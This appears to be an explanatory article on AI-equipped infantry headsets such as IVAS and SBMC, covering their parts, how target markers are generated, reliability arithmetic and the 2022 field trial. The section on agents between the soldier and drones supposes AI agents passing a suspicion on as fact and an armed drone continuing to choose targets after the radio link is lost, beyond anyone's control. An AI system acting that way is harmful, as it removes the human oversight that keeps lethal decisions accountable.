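# The trusted digital soldier: AI worn by infantry, how reliable it is and who answers for it

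## What "trusted digital soldier" means

A digital soldier is a foot soldier who wears networked sensors, a display and a small computer running artificial intelligence (AI), and who still makes or approves the decisions. "Trusted" means that the soldier has good reason to rely on the equipment when a mistake could kill someone. The full phrase describes an idea rather than a particular programme. The display may be a pair of goggles that lay maps and markers over the wearer's view (a heads-up display) or a screen on the forearm. The US Army has worked on such equipment since about 1990 and has cancelled two large programmes. Germany and Britain are now buying networked soldier equipment.

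Suppose a squad leader is approaching a building at dusk, and the goggles draw a red box around a figure in an upstairs window. The figure may be a gunman, a resident or a coat on a hook, and the leader has a second or two to decide. The box is a cue, meaning any marker, label or recommendation that the AI shows the soldier. Cues go wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the AI marks something as a target when it isn't one. In a miss, it fails to mark a real target, and the leader sees the same unmarked window as if the room were empty.

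An autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself. The squad leader's goggles don't, because a person still has to look at the window and choose to fire. The distinction is less clear once the leader can also give orders to an armed drone. If the leader orders the drone to fire at the person in that window, a human has still chosen the target, but if the order is to clear the street, the drone selects the targets and is therefore an autonomous weapon.

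The digital soldier's equipment comes off at the end of the patrol, unlike the chemical or genetic changes made to soldiers in films. War on the Rocks' *Tracing the Future Soldier's Tech Stack* reviewed the research proposals of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and found ideas for changing what a soldier's body does without permanently altering the DNA, and for red blood cells that release helpful compounds in tough conditions. Some devices are harder to classify. Frazier, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DOTMLPF-P*, a forecast by students at the US Army War College, expect non-invasive devices that interpret brain signals to become a likely way of communicating with machines by 2040. A headset like that would still count as equipment because the soldier can take it off.

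AI at headquarters serves planners, who can compare several options and argue about them with colleagues, unlike the squad leader in front of the window. In July 2026 the Army Research Laboratory took COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates and compares possible plans for staff officers, to a large exercise in California. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, a release on the US military's news service, DVIDS, gives the aim as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds. Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the shared data and software network behind such tools, and it is meant to run from soldier to corps. *Army Modernization* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes it as the longer-term of the Army's two efforts to modernise its battlefield networks. Information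 from headquarters may well end up on the squad leader's display.

### From Land Warrior to Soldier Borne Mission Command

In the late 1980s a research analyst named James Schoening imagined a small wearable computer with a wireless link and a helmet display. According to *The Land Warrior Soldier System* (Clifton and Copeland, 2008), he and a colleague had an early version, the Soldier's Computer, ready for an Army trade show by 1990, and in 1993 the Army approved the need for what became Land Warrior. GAO's *Battlefield Automation* (1996) reports that by the mid-1990s the Army also wanted a vast network that would give everyone from soldier to commander the same picture of the battlefield at the same time.

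The Army ended Land Warrior in early 2007. An Army official said in Nextgov's *Army kills $2B Land Warrior program* (2007) that weight and battery life both counted against it. By then, though, the manufacturer had got the system down to 9 pounds (about 4 kg) with a 12-hour battery. An infantry battalion took it to Iraq anyway and used it well enough that Congress restored some of the money. Clifton and Copeland attribute the early failure to immature technology, poor acceptance among soldiers and weak support from senior leaders.

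Its successor, named Nett Warrior in 2010, was meant for leaders, down to the head of a small team, rather than every rifleman. It too had a display in front of the eye at first. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported that in a trial of three competing designs, voice messages were unclear and the equipment gave off too much light at night. In 2011 the Army replaced the helmet display, keyboard and separate computer with a single device based on smartphone technology. To make this possible, it relaxed some requirements, including that the device survive immersion in water.

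The Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS) put the display back in front of the soldier's eyes. Microsoft's goggles combined thermal and low-light sensors, a body-worn computer and a radio, and were supposed to show the view from the rifle's sight inside the display. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, the system was meant to make soldiers better at detecting, identifying and engaging the enemy. The Army spent seven years on it, and Army Times' *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (2026) puts the cost at nearly $2 billion. Almost 10,000 sets will stay in storage, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), after soldiers found them hard to wear and no better than what they already had.

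In April 2025 the Army approved transferring the contract from Microsoft to the defence company Anduril and renamed the next generation Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC). Anduril now competes with Rivet, whose militarised smart glasses look quite unlike the IVAS goggles, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2* mentions a possible choice between designs in 2028.

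Other armies are working on the same problem, mostly with less emphasis on goggles:

- Germany has ordered enough of its IdZ-ES soldier system to equip 353 platoons, over 12,000 soldiers in all, as the manufacturer Rheinmetall (2026) announced.
- Britain is buying the Dismounted Data System, a set of AI-capable radios, headsets and tablets, under a contract worth up to £86 million, according to UK Ministry of Defence's *Soldiers to get new AI-capable radios, headsets and tablets*.
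- France links troops on foot to command posts and armoured vehicles through its SCORPION programme, which Defence IQ's *How the transparent battlefield is transforming dismounted soldier modernisation* describes briefly.
- Australia's contribution here is a concept paper and not a purchase: Skinner (2019), in *The Integrated Digital Soldier System*, argued for putting a soldier's knowledge of the battlefield into a heads-up display.

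### What the AI does

An AI model is a program that has learned its task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. One model might learn from thousands of labelled pictures to pick out people or trucks. A language model learns from text, and can answer questions or turn an ordinary sentence into instructions for a machine. Either kind can run in a distant data centre or on an edge device, here a computer that the soldier carries and that works without a link to the data centre. In *The Virtual Sixth Sense*, an essay on AI for small infantry units, Padgett would rather do much of the computing elsewhere, so that soldiers carry less, and keep a basic set of functions on the body for when the network fails. An enemy can cut the network by jamming radios, so it matters how much fits in that basic set.

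In the squad leader's goggles, the AI could have any of four roles.

The most modest use is showing information. The display gives the leader a map, the positions of the rest of the squad and perhaps a thermal image of the window. The image shows a warm shape, and the leader decides what it means. The display can still mislead, for example if a position is a minute old, but the system does not assess who is in the room.

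Recognition software adds the red box. Padgett's essay describes a similar display, in which small red boxes mark emerging threats and green ones mark friendly troops. When a squad leader enters a building, the display shows a 97% probability that a man's face matches a wanted person. After a voice comparison, the software labels the identification conclusive. The scenario illustrates well what supporters hope for, but nothing in it goes wrong. No box marks a bystander, and the man really is the wanted enemy scientist.

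A recommendation goes further than a label. The system might advise the leader to keep the squad behind a wall while a neighbouring unit covers the window. Smack Technologies is developing a wrist-worn screen to make such recommendations. Its chief executive, Andy Markoff, says in Military Times' *Defense startup raises $61 million to put AI into a wrist-worn display* (2026) that it would offer options based on the commander's goal and on what adjacent units are doing. He says it is meant to inform the operator's decision, not make it. The advice can still be bad when every box on the display is correct, because the plan behind it rests on assumptions the leader may not see.

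Finally, the AI can act through drones. This takes an AI agent, a model that accepts a goal and carries out steps towards it by operating software or machines. Rivet's chief executive, Dave Marra, told Military Times that a soldier should be able to ask a drone in everyday language to circle over a hill, look at a target and send back video. Our squad leader would ask it to look through the window. Marra also wants agents and robots to give each other tasks. This would be convenient, but it would make it harder to tell exactly what the soldier ordered.

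A single headset can combine these roles. *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, an article in the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Україна that relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes Anduril's plans for image recognition that picks out enemy trucks and artillery, alongside commercial language models that turn speech into commands for equipment. A soldier could use a language model to call for the evacuation of a casualty, which involves no target. Asking whether the AI in such a headset is safe to rely on therefore makes little sense without saying which of its jobs is meant.

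### The argument for augmentation

Augmentation means using technology to make the soldier more capable, as opposed to taking the soldier's place. The case for it needs five premises:

1. Soldiers lose fights for want of information.
2. Worn equipment can supply the information and keep working.
3. The AI's output is accurate enough.
4. A soldier under fire can rely on that output to the right degree, following it when it improves the decision and ignoring it when it doesn't.
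5. Its performance can be shown beforehand, and someone answers when it fails.

All five have to hold for the conclusion to follow, but they don't matter equally for every role. Showing friendly positions on a map doesn't involve recognising faces or weapons, so someone who doubts the AI's accuracy could still support the map. The same person should be much more worried about an armed drone that acts on the red box.

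Supporters say the most about information. Skinner thinks situational awareness (knowing where you are, where everyone else is and what is about to happen) matters more than a soldier's mobility, firepower or armour, because whoever understands the situation first can dictate the terms of the fight. Artillery and aircraft can deliver far more firepower than a rifle, so Skinner thinks the modern soldier's main job is to be a sensor, with small arms as a last resort. Yet in 2019 Australian soldiers could pass on what they saw only by voice, and only the operator of a platoon's small drone could see its video, even though the same soldiers could share live video with friends on their phones in barracks.

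Clifton and Copeland draw on experience in Iraq and Afghanistan, where Army vehicles carried screens that tracked friendly forces, but infantry lost that picture when they got out. They had to return to the vehicle or use a radio, a map board, a compass and a grease pencil. Meanwhile, insurgents fought at close quarters to reduce the Americans' advantage in firepower. Many commands formally asked for something better. In a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026), the British defence minister Luke Pollard said that live information on friendly and enemy positions reduces misidentification and the risk of friendly fire. DE&S, Britain's defence procurement body, says the system lets soldiers make some decisions in minutes that once took hours.

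It seems clear that infantry have lacked information that others on the battlefield had, and that they wanted it. DOT&E, which had no equipment to sell, considered the value of a system like Nett Warrior established, partly because three units had deployed with the older Land Warrior between 2007 and 2011. But these sources don't show that soldiers lose fights because they lack information, and none includes a count of such fights. Copeland, who had represented users of Army soldier systems, was also about to take a job on Land Warrior's successor.

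Soldiers can also have more information without knowing more. In a story that Skinner repeats but could not verify, one man at a headquarters in Afghanistan needed nine days to read a single day's chat messages and emails. Skinner also warns that physically overloading soldiers dulls their thinking, so a heavy device could take away some of the awareness it was supposed to provide. The premise is most plausible in the narrow form that soldiers sometimes come to harm because a particular fact someone else already has doesn't reach them in time.

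The remaining premises are more demanding, both for the technology and for the people using it. Anduril promises "superhuman perception and decision-making capabilities" (quoted in Army Times), but IVAS showed that soldiers may prefer their old goggles. Relying on the equipment is a problem even when it works. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for the US Army of the difficulties in pairing soldiers with AI, observes that members of the best small units can recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait. Soldiers build that familiarity over a long time together, and it isn't obvious how they would build it with software.

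### Sending a machine instead

The rival view is that the money is better spent on getting soldiers out of the most dangerous places. Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer, described a version of this in an interview with The Washington Times (2026), in which drones and ground robots, not soldiers, would make first contact with the enemy. In a demonstration the newspaper also covered, an uncrewed vehicle towed an explosive line charge up to an obstacle and fired it to blast a path, so no soldier had to sit in the vehicle and take the shock wave. If a robot can do a soldier's job, buying that soldier better goggles looks like a poor investment.

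An essay from the Internet Governance Project argues the opposite, that new tools replace old tools rather than the people who use them. Soldiers today carry about 45 kg, roughly what a Roman legionary carried, because each time equipment got lighter, armies gave the individual more to do. Tanks replaced horses, but the cavalryman stayed and got a wider job. This history is a useful corrective to the idea that every advance in AI removes a soldier, but it is a weaker precedent than it looks, because a tank of that era needed a crew and the dispute is over whether the next machine will. For small-unit combat, the essay proposes using AI to train soldiers for surprises, so it only indirectly supports a display that advises them during a fight.

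The choice probably depends on the task. The argument for a robot is strong when the task is blasting a path through a known obstacle, which requires little judgment about people. The case of the figure in the window is harder. A drone could look first so that the squad leader would not have to approach, but someone would still have to decide from its video whether the figure was a gunman or a resident, quite possibly with the help of the same red box. Replacing the soldier at the window would remove much of the physical danger and the need for some of the worn equipment, but the task would still require accurate recognition, a person who knows when to doubt it, and someone to answer for the shot.

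## What the soldier would carry

The squad leader needs a way to receive information, whether approaching the building or sending a drone to look first. *Army's new light brigades advance C2 transformation* (Bailey, 2025) describes how an infantry lieutenant in the 10th Mountain Division did this in February 2025, using a two-channel radio connected to an Android device that ran map software. That works, but anyone reading the map has to look away from the street. A head-worn display avoids this but needs more equipment to support it.

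### The parts

The cancelled IVAS goggles show roughly what a soldier would carry. DOT&E lists a display, night sensors, a radio, a body-worn computer (known as a puck), a compass, a wireless link to the rifle's sight and three batteries. The newer designs mostly rearrange these parts.

A see-through display adds light to what the wearer already sees, so if it fails, the soldier can still see through it. The alternative is a small screen close to the eye that shows a camera's view of the world. This gives the software control over the whole image, but if the screen freezes, the soldier has to push it aside to see anything. The display itself doesn't need to run AI. It gets its images from the computer and relies on motion sensors to keep each marker in place as the head turns. A wider view isn't always worth the added size and weight. The last version of IVAS covered 60 degrees, down from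 70 in earlier versions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* (2025).

Glasses also fog up. Smack's Andy Markoff, a former Marine Raider, told Military Times that in the jungle at night he would rather risk a branch in the eye than wear them. His company is developing the wrist-worn screen instead, but in September 2026 it had been working on it for only about four months and had no working prototype.

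At night, a low-light sensor amplifies whatever light there is, while a thermal sensor detects heat and works in complete darkness. Ordinary window glass blocks most of the heat radiation that thermal sensors pick up, so the squad leader will see a warm shape upstairs only if the window is open. Recognition software works on the images from both kinds of sensor, so it can't find anything that neither captures.

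A very short-range radio link sends the rifle sight's picture to the headset. DOT&E describes its purpose as passive targeting, meaning the soldier can aim without switching on a laser that an enemy with night vision might notice. The link needs no AI or outside network, but it gives the computer a second camera that points wherever the rifle points. The 5,000 first-version IVAS sets that the Army already bought in 2022 also reportedly had a weapon-sight link, according to the Congressional Research Service.

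Most of the AI on the body runs on the puck or an equivalent computer, which runs the recognition model, keeps the map and draws the markers. Larger models produce more heat and drain the battery faster, which limits the size of the model it can run. Some of the work can move to a nearby vehicle, though this helps less when the squad has walked far from it. In *Anduril Awarded Contract to Redefine the Future of Mixed Reality*, a company announcement published in Soldier Systems Daily, Anduril says its field tests used computers on vehicles as well as on soldiers.

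The IVAS radio carried data within a company, a unit of roughly a hundred soldiers or more, but it didn't necessarily remove the need to carry another radio. A photograph in *Soldier Borne Mission Command Surrogate System C1M1 2025* (Montanaro, 2025), from an August 2025 exercise at Camp Beauregard, Louisiana, shows a platoon leader using the new headset while talking to squad leaders on a separate handheld radio.

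All of this needs power. The three IVAS batteries were shaped to fit the body, which made them easier to wear but no lighter. An Army research programme, summarised by the contracting site HigherGov, covers wearable fuel cells and ways of scavenging power for radios, night vision, weapon sensors and heads-up displays. These are still research aims, so a soldier on a longer patrol needs spare batteries or somewhere to recharge.

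Soldiers may have to use the controller in gloves while being shot at. Quay Barnett, who runs Anduril's soldier-systems business, said in DefenseScoop's *Anduril redesigns tech for Army's Soldier Borne Mission Command program* that the old buttons "were not good". Anduril replaced them with a dial that the soldier can also press. A short hold brings up quick information, a long hold brings up more detail, and letting go clears it. Barnett says some functions went from 21 clicks to two. The squad leader has only a second or two to judge the window, which is too short for 21 clicks.

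To place nearly every marker, such as a map symbol over a building, the system needs the soldier's position and the direction the soldier is looking. IVAS had a built-in compass for navigation. Elbit promises "assured positioning", the industry's usual term for positioning that still works when an enemy jams or fakes satellite signals, but doesn't explain the method in its announcement.

Health sensors play a surprisingly small part. UploadVR's *The US Army Will Test Hundreds Of Anduril & Rivet AR Headsets* lists scanning nearby people for a high temperature among the uses of IVAS, but this does not monitor the wearer's own health. Anduril's first set of SBMC parts has no health sensor. Rivet's contract covers watches, which could measure a pulse, but Rivet's chief executive, Marra, presents the equipment as a tool for targeting, navigation and technical work.

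### Three designs

SBMC is meant for US Army soldiers at company level and below. Three firms are developing prototypes under contracts worth about $475 million in total. None of the designs is in regular service.

At Camp Beauregard, soldiers wore a surrogate headset so that the Army could try the software before the new hardware existed. Anduril says it used the last IVAS headsets and connected them to Lattice, its software for combining data from many sensors and machines. Anduril also leads the software side of the programme, which the Army calls SBMC-Architecture. According to Montanaro, soldiers could use the surrogate to share plans, live video, pictures and map points. An infantry company has therefore tried these functions, but on goggles that the Army has since abandoned.

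Anduril's own hardware comes in two phases. The phase-one set has glasses, a sensor bar, a computer, a battery and a controller. Anduril developed the glasses with Meta and Oakley. The sensor bar stays stowed by day and comes down over the glasses at night to provide low-light and thermal images. Barnett says the full heads-up display weighs about 110 grams, which presumably excludes the computer and battery. He also says Anduril doesn't believe the sensor bar is the right solution at night.

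Phase two replaces it with digital night vision. A conventional night-vision tube brightens the scene without a computer processing the image. A digital system records the scene with a camera and shows it on a screen, so software can add the same maps and markers at night as during the day. Barnett says the new screens widen the field of view by about 70% compared with current night vision, and Defense Daily specifies that the gain is horizontal. The figure comes from the maker, and soldiers have yet to test the finished design.

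Barnett told reporters in August 2026 that Anduril had provided phase-one headsets in the "low hundreds", and soldiers from the 75th Ranger Regiment had recently tried the equipment near Seattle. Anduril then clarified that it still owned those headsets and that they were not formal contract deliveries, which will be of the phase-two design. Barnett spoke of several hundred phase-two headsets, while a company spokesperson said there would be 170 prototypes, with more to follow in initial production for testing. Anduril expects testing to start in late January or early February 2027. A choice between suppliers and a production award could come in fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027.

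EagleEye, which often appears in the same stories, is an Anduril product family, not another Army programme. Anduril says it developed the family independently, according to Frag Out! Magazine's *Anduril’s EagleEye Puts Mission Command and AI Directly into the Warfighter’s Helmet*. EagleEye comes as a helmet, a visor or glasses. At its launch, Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, promised "an AI partner embedded in your display", as Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025) reported.

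David Goodrich, the head of Anduril's Australian subsidiary, told Majumdar that EagleEye was designed to meet the US Army's SBMC requirements (*Anduril promotes new AI-based combat helmet for Australia*). He was promoting it for two Australian programmes, Land 300 for close combat and Land 4140 for communications and decision-making. For Land 4140, he suggested first bringing together the data from equipment that Australian soldiers already have. That could be useful even if Australia never buys the helmet.

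Rivet's Hard Spec is a thick pair of glasses with a cable that runs round an ordinary helmet. The soldier also carries a small computer that does the processing. Marra says in Defense One's *Army picks startup Rivet to build AI-enabled soldier glasses* (2025) that the eyewear has to protect against fragments and enemy lasers as well as show a map. The system runs on Android so that units can customize it. Marra previously led the Microsoft team that held the contract for IVAS, the earlier effort that failed.

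Given that background, his claim that Rivet's product "exceeds the Army's requirements", reported by Breaking Defense (2025), is interesting but not independent. The contract is worth $195 million and covers 470 devices over 18 months from September 2025. By October 2026 Rivet had delivered its first 70 prototypes, according to Marra in Military Times. If those count towards the 470, the company had roughly five months to deliver the other 400. Rivet's 70 had gone to the Army, unlike Anduril's phase-one sets.

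The third supplier, Elbit Systems of America, joined in March 2026 under a $120.5 million contract. Its press release, which appears on the page for Soldier Systems Daily's *Army’s Combined Arms Command to Integrate Maven C2 Smart System into Training* (2026), describes a head-worn system that combines several types of sensors with positioning and shares images and threat data across the unit. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton is building the software, including the networking and what Elbit calls AI-enabled insights.

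Elbit already makes night-vision goggles with data displays, but the release doesn't state the weight, the field of view or what the AI recognises. Its promise of awareness "without burden, distraction, or delay" is advertising. A company official said in Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort, Will Test Prototypes* that Elbit would deliver and test prototypes in 2026.

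### How the red box reaches the squad leader's eye

Several steps produce the box around the figure in the window, and a mistake at any of them can put the box in the wrong place or give it the wrong meaning. Designs will differ, but a simplified version goes like this.

The headset's sensors send the computer a stream of images of the front of the building. At dusk, the low-light image might show the outline of a person behind a window while the thermal image shows nothing because of the glass. The software has to combine the two images or choose between them.

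The next step is detection, in which a model searches each image for areas that resemble something it was trained to find. It gives each area a score, and the system draws a box only if the score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, such as a box around the coat on the hook, but causes more misses, so someone has to choose the balance before the patrol starts.

Classification attaches a label to the area. Tracking means recognising that the figure in this image is the same one as a moment ago. In a statement quoted by the Congressional Research Service, Anduril says Lattice can detect, track and classify every object of interest near the operator. Marra has a broader ambition for Rivet, and told Defense One that he wants to recognise "nouns on the battlefield", including good guys and bad guys.

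A model can learn the shape of a truck, or of a rifle if enough of it is visible. But whether a person is hostile depends on what that person is doing and why, and much of that may be missing from the image. The label "person with long object" would therefore be much closer to the evidence than "enemy", even if both were produced from the same image.

The system can then check whether the figure is a friendly soldier. This is hard because the camera gives a direction, while the squad's radios give positions on a map. To compare them, the computer needs the leader's own position, the direction of view and the distance to the window. It must estimate the distance from the image or a map, or measure it with a laser. If the window is 50 metres away and the compass is wrong by 5 degrees, the figure's calculated position is more than 4 metres off to one side, about the width of a room. Old position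 data adds to the error, since a soldier walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 15 metres in ten seconds.

A correct match can keep a soldier from shooting someone on their own side, but the lack of a match doesn't show that a person is an enemy. Residents don't carry Army radios, and a friendly soldier's radio can fail, so this comparison can't distinguish either of them from the enemy. If the software draws a red box around anyone who doesn't match a friendly position, it treats everyone without a working Army radio as a threat.

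Finally, the computer draws the box in the display and has to keep it on the right window while the leader moves. If the leader shares it, everyone in the squad may see a marker on the building within seconds, which is an advantage over describing one of eight windows by voice. But all the markers come from one detection by the leader's headset, so a red box on four displays still counts as one sighting.

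### What needs the network

Equipment worn by the soldier can do much of this work. The table shows a plausible division of the work for the squad leader's headset and the effect of losing the radio link.

| Function | Where it can run | When the link drops |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing images | Sensors on the headset or rifle | Continues |
| Detecting and classifying | Body-worn computer | Continues with the model already loaded |
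| Checking for friendly troops | Body-worn computer, with positions from the radio | Continues with old positions |
| Drawing the box | Body-worn computer and display | Continues |
| Sharing the box with the squad | Data radio | Stops, leaving voice and hand signals |
| Drone video and new orders to the drone | Radio link to the drone | Stops |
| Intelligence and plans from headquarters | Wider Army network | The soldier keeps the last version received |

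The check for friendly troops is the dangerous entry because the display can look normal while the information under it gets older. A dead video feed is obvious, and the leader will know not to wait for it. For example, the link could drop before another squad enters the building from the back and one of its soldiers goes upstairs to the window. The leader's headset would still detect a person, find no friendly position in that room and draw a red box, even though every part on the leader's body had worked as designed. Showing the age of each position, or removing old ones, would help, although a soldier with two seconds to react may not read a timestamp.

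A soldier can also lose one link and keep another. The rifle sight sends data to the headset over a metre or so, while squad members exchange data by radio. Some systems use a mesh, in which each radio passes on messages for the others, so messages can still get through if one radio is lost. Defense Advancement's *AI-Powered Helmet System Unveiled for Warfighter Command & Control* repeats Anduril's claim that Lattice's mesh keeps command working when connections are poor. A mesh still needs at least one usable path. In Anduril's tests, soldiers gave orders to drones more than three kilometres away, but they used a line-of-sight radio connection, which a hill or a large building can interrupt.

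NGC2, the wider command network beyond the squad, offers private 5G, satellite and ground links so that a unit can switch when one fails (DVIDS, *Army leaders*). The version that Lockheed Martin is building also has AI tools that process speech and chat messages for spot reports, which are short accounts of what a soldier has just seen (Taylor, 2026, *Command and control prototype demonstrated during U.S. Army exercise by Lockheed Martin*). The squad leader could say what is in the window, and the report would appear on a map at headquarters without anyone typing it.

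Not every squad can rely on NGC2 yet. After a ten-day exercise in July 2026 with some 10,000 participants, the general whose division tested the system called it "functional but not optimized", according to the journalist Terrill. The Army planned to begin wider delivery with a corps headquarters, far above squad level.

Software updates need a connection too. Anduril says it has cut the time for an over-the-air update from two days to 15 minutes and sends updates to the field daily. Faster updates get fixes to soldiers sooner. But with daily updates, two squads could have different versions if one has been out of contact for a week, and the software might draw a box around the same figure in one squad's displays but not in the other's.

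### Language models that run locally

A soldier without a network link can't use a language model in a distant data centre. EdgeRunner AI, which specialises in military models, has worked with the US Army's AI centre on one that needs no outside connection. The company's *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate* presents EdgeRunner-Camo as an open-weight model, meaning that users can keep a copy and run it on their own hardware. The developers trained it further on Army data, and the company reports up to 37% fewer errors on tests created for the project.

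"Locally" could mean on a server in a command post or on a small computer worn on a soldier's vest. The announcement gives neither the model's size nor the hardware it requires. EdgeRunner-Camo shows that the Army has a model designed to work without a network, but not that an infantry soldier can carry the hardware to run it and still have enough battery for the night sensors.

Anduril is spending its own money on voice control and on what Barnett calls "frontier models being body worn", neither of which was in the original SBMC programme. Frontier models, the most capable available, normally run in data centres, so a soldier would probably wear either a smaller model or a connection to a large one. The two can look identical while the link works, but when it drops, only the smaller model can still answer, perhaps less well. A system that switched between them without telling the soldier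 would be hard to get used to.

Some uses are fairly undemanding. Marra gives the example of a trained soldier who has to do an uncommon repair. The glasses could show the procedure without a paper manual, and a language model could find the right page from a spoken question. The soldier can usually stop and check a strange instruction before following it. A soldier who asked the same model whether a figure upstairs was a threat would have much less time to check the answer, and the model's only information about the situation would come from the sensors and the question.

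### An agent between the soldier and the drone

Soldiers can already direct drones from a headset. Montanaro reports that at Camp Beauregard the company used the surrogate system to identify targets and send out medium-range reconnaissance drones. The soldiers could also watch a drone's video as it flew and pass control of it to someone else. They gave the drone a task and software handled the flying, which Anduril says makes a dedicated drone pilot unnecessary.

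Rivet proposes to put an AI agent between the soldier and the machines. In Marra's example of the drone and the hill, an agent would have to turn the soldier's speech into text and work out which hill the soldier meant, perhaps from the direction the glasses were pointing. Then it would choose a drone, plan a route and send the commands. If the first drone ran low on power, the agent could assign another. In the fuller version, where agents and robots give each other tasks, a drone that spotted something might assign a ground robot to take a closer look without checking with the soldier.

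This would help a squad leader, who already has a team to lead. Flying one drone takes attention, and directing five by hand would be close to impossible in a fight. Speaking normally is also easier than memorising commands, unless it is noisy or the soldier needs to be silent.

Ordinary speech is vague, however, and an agent has to fill in what the speaker left out. "That hill" could be either of two hills. In Marra's example, the soldier also calls the thing a target before the drone has looked at it. A human scout would probably treat this as a suspicion to check. An agent might pass it on as fact, so that the next machine receives a task about a target without the soldier's original sentence. In the window example, "look at the person upstairs" would be a safer instruction than "look at the gunman upstairs". An agent could also repeat its interpretation and ask for approval, which would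 catch some errors but use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Military Times describes the agent plan as Rivet's longer-term goal, and the 70 delivered prototypes are not evidence that it works. One difficulty will be radio failure after the soldier has given an order. The soldier can no longer cancel the order, so someone has to decide in advance whether the drone should continue, wait or return. For a camera drone looking through a window, all three are probably acceptable. If the drone is armed and has been ordered to clear the street, continuing means it keeps choosing targets with nobody able to stop it.

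## Whether the equipment works and helps in the field

A squad leader's headset has to keep working on the third night of a patrol, after rain, a few falls and several battery changes. Reliability is the probability that equipment does its specified job for a stated time under stated conditions. Effectiveness means that the unit does better with the equipment than without it. Acceptance means that soldiers will wear it. People often confuse the three and treat reports that soldiers like the equipment as proof that it works and helps.

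In March 2022 a late prototype of IVAS met its requirement for the average time between complete breakdowns, according to DOT&E, but soldiers were no more satisfied with its sensors or with their own ability to detect and recognise the enemy. In a test that summer, leaders and soldiers found that the next version improved navigation and the coordination of unit movements. But the test summary, reported by Stars and Stripes, also criticised that version for too many failures of essential functions.

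Soldiers can also like equipment before anyone knows whether it helps. *Soldiers Train With – And Praise – Nett Warrior System of the Future* (Montanaro, 2025) describes a three-day event in Germany where soldiers tried new devices and gave feedback. Their praise suggests they would wear the equipment, but it doesn't show whether squads fight better with it. The Army argues that soldiers can also be slow to accept equipment that does help, and gives night-vision goggles and machine guns as examples, in its reply to the Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the Army’s Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (DoD OIG, 2022).

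### The arithmetic of a 72-hour mission

The simplest model of breakdowns assumes a constant failure rate, which means that a set that has worked for 71 hours is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a fresh one. The probability of getting through a time t without a failure is then

R(t) = exp(−t/MTBF)

where MTBF is the mean time between failures. With an MTBF of 72 hours, the chance of completing a 72-hour mission without a failure is exp(−1), or about 37%. It is easy to read a 72-hour MTBF as a promise that the set will last 72 hours. In fact, half of such sets will have failed by about hour 50, and the mean is higher only because a few last much longer. To give a soldier a 95% chance of finishing the mission without a failure, the MTBF would have to be about 1,400 hours.

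A set also has several parts that can fail. Suppose it needs its display, computer, radio, battery and rifle-sight link, and each has a 98% chance of lasting the mission. The chance that all five last is 0.98 to the power of 5, or about 90%. A nine-soldier squad depends on 45 such parts, so the chance that all nine sets last is 0.98 to the power of 45, or about 40%. The 98% is an invented figure, but the calculation shows how a squad can have at least one set fail on most missions even when each part seems dependable.

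Multiplying like this assumes that the failures are independent, meaning that one failure makes no other more likely. In the field they often share a cause. Cold weakens every battery in the squad, and a faulty software update can reach every headset. In the extreme case, where the nine sets always fail together, the chance that all nine work would rise from 40% to 90%. But the squad would also have a 10% chance of losing every set at once, compared with less than one in a billion if failures were independent. A squad can probably manage with one dead headset, since its wearer can follow the others. Losing all nine at night is far worse, especially if everyone left their old goggles behind to save weight.

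### The 2022 trial of IVAS

The most informative public test of a digital soldier's equipment took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in May and June 2022. The Army had planned it for September 2021 but postponed it to fix problems. Roque reports in *US Army soldiers experienced physical side-effects using IVAS, Pentagon report finds* that soldiers in the 2021 tests had headaches, nausea and neck strain and could not complete essential combat tasks. Stars and Stripes (2022) reported in January that the testing office considered the system promising but not yet proven as a "fighting goggle".

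An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with IVAS 1.0 and one with its existing equipment, which included Nett Warrior and two types of night-vision goggles. Soldiers also fired live ammunition on three ranges. They shot individually from a static position on the first, moved and fired in pairs (buddy teams) on the second, and moved and fired as whole squads on the third. They completed every range by day and by night, with both IVAS and their existing equipment.

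The company was more successful on its missions with the existing equipment than with IVAS. On the buddy-team range, soldiers wearing IVAS hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them. DOT&E did not publish the number of hits or the times. Its public summary gives no comparison for the other two ranges.

Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as disorientation, dizziness, eyestrain, headaches, nausea, neck strain or tunnel vision. According to Stars and Stripes, more than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms after less than three hours, on missions that lasted 72 hours. The Army replied that the finding of "physical impairment" overstated the problem, but promised significant improvements to comfort and fit.

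The soldiers' other complaints included poor vision in low light, a narrow view to the sides, difficulty shooting and being unable to tell friend from foe. The last is probably the worst for the squad leader looking up at the window, because the extra sensors and the shared map should be most useful for telling the two apart.

The trial's baseline is weak because it comes from a single mission with the old equipment, and the company might have had an easier three days. The soldiers also knew their old goggles well. Task & Purpose's *The Army’s futuristic new goggles actually make soldiers less lethal* raises the possibility that they performed poorly because they were still learning the new system. More practice might well have narrowed the gap in shooting, but it seems less likely to relieve neck strain or improve a weak sensor.

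DOT&E later wrote that it could not determine whether IVAS 1.0 was effective, because the sets in the trial did not represent the production model. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether soldiers should wear headsets at all. But the results from the missions, the buddy-team shooting and the symptoms are consistent with each other, which is fairly good evidence that this version left this company worse off.

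### Which failures the Army counted

The testers counted two kinds of headset failure separately. A system abort makes the whole headset unusable. An essential function failure disables something the mission needs, perhaps the thermal image, though the rest of the headset may still work.

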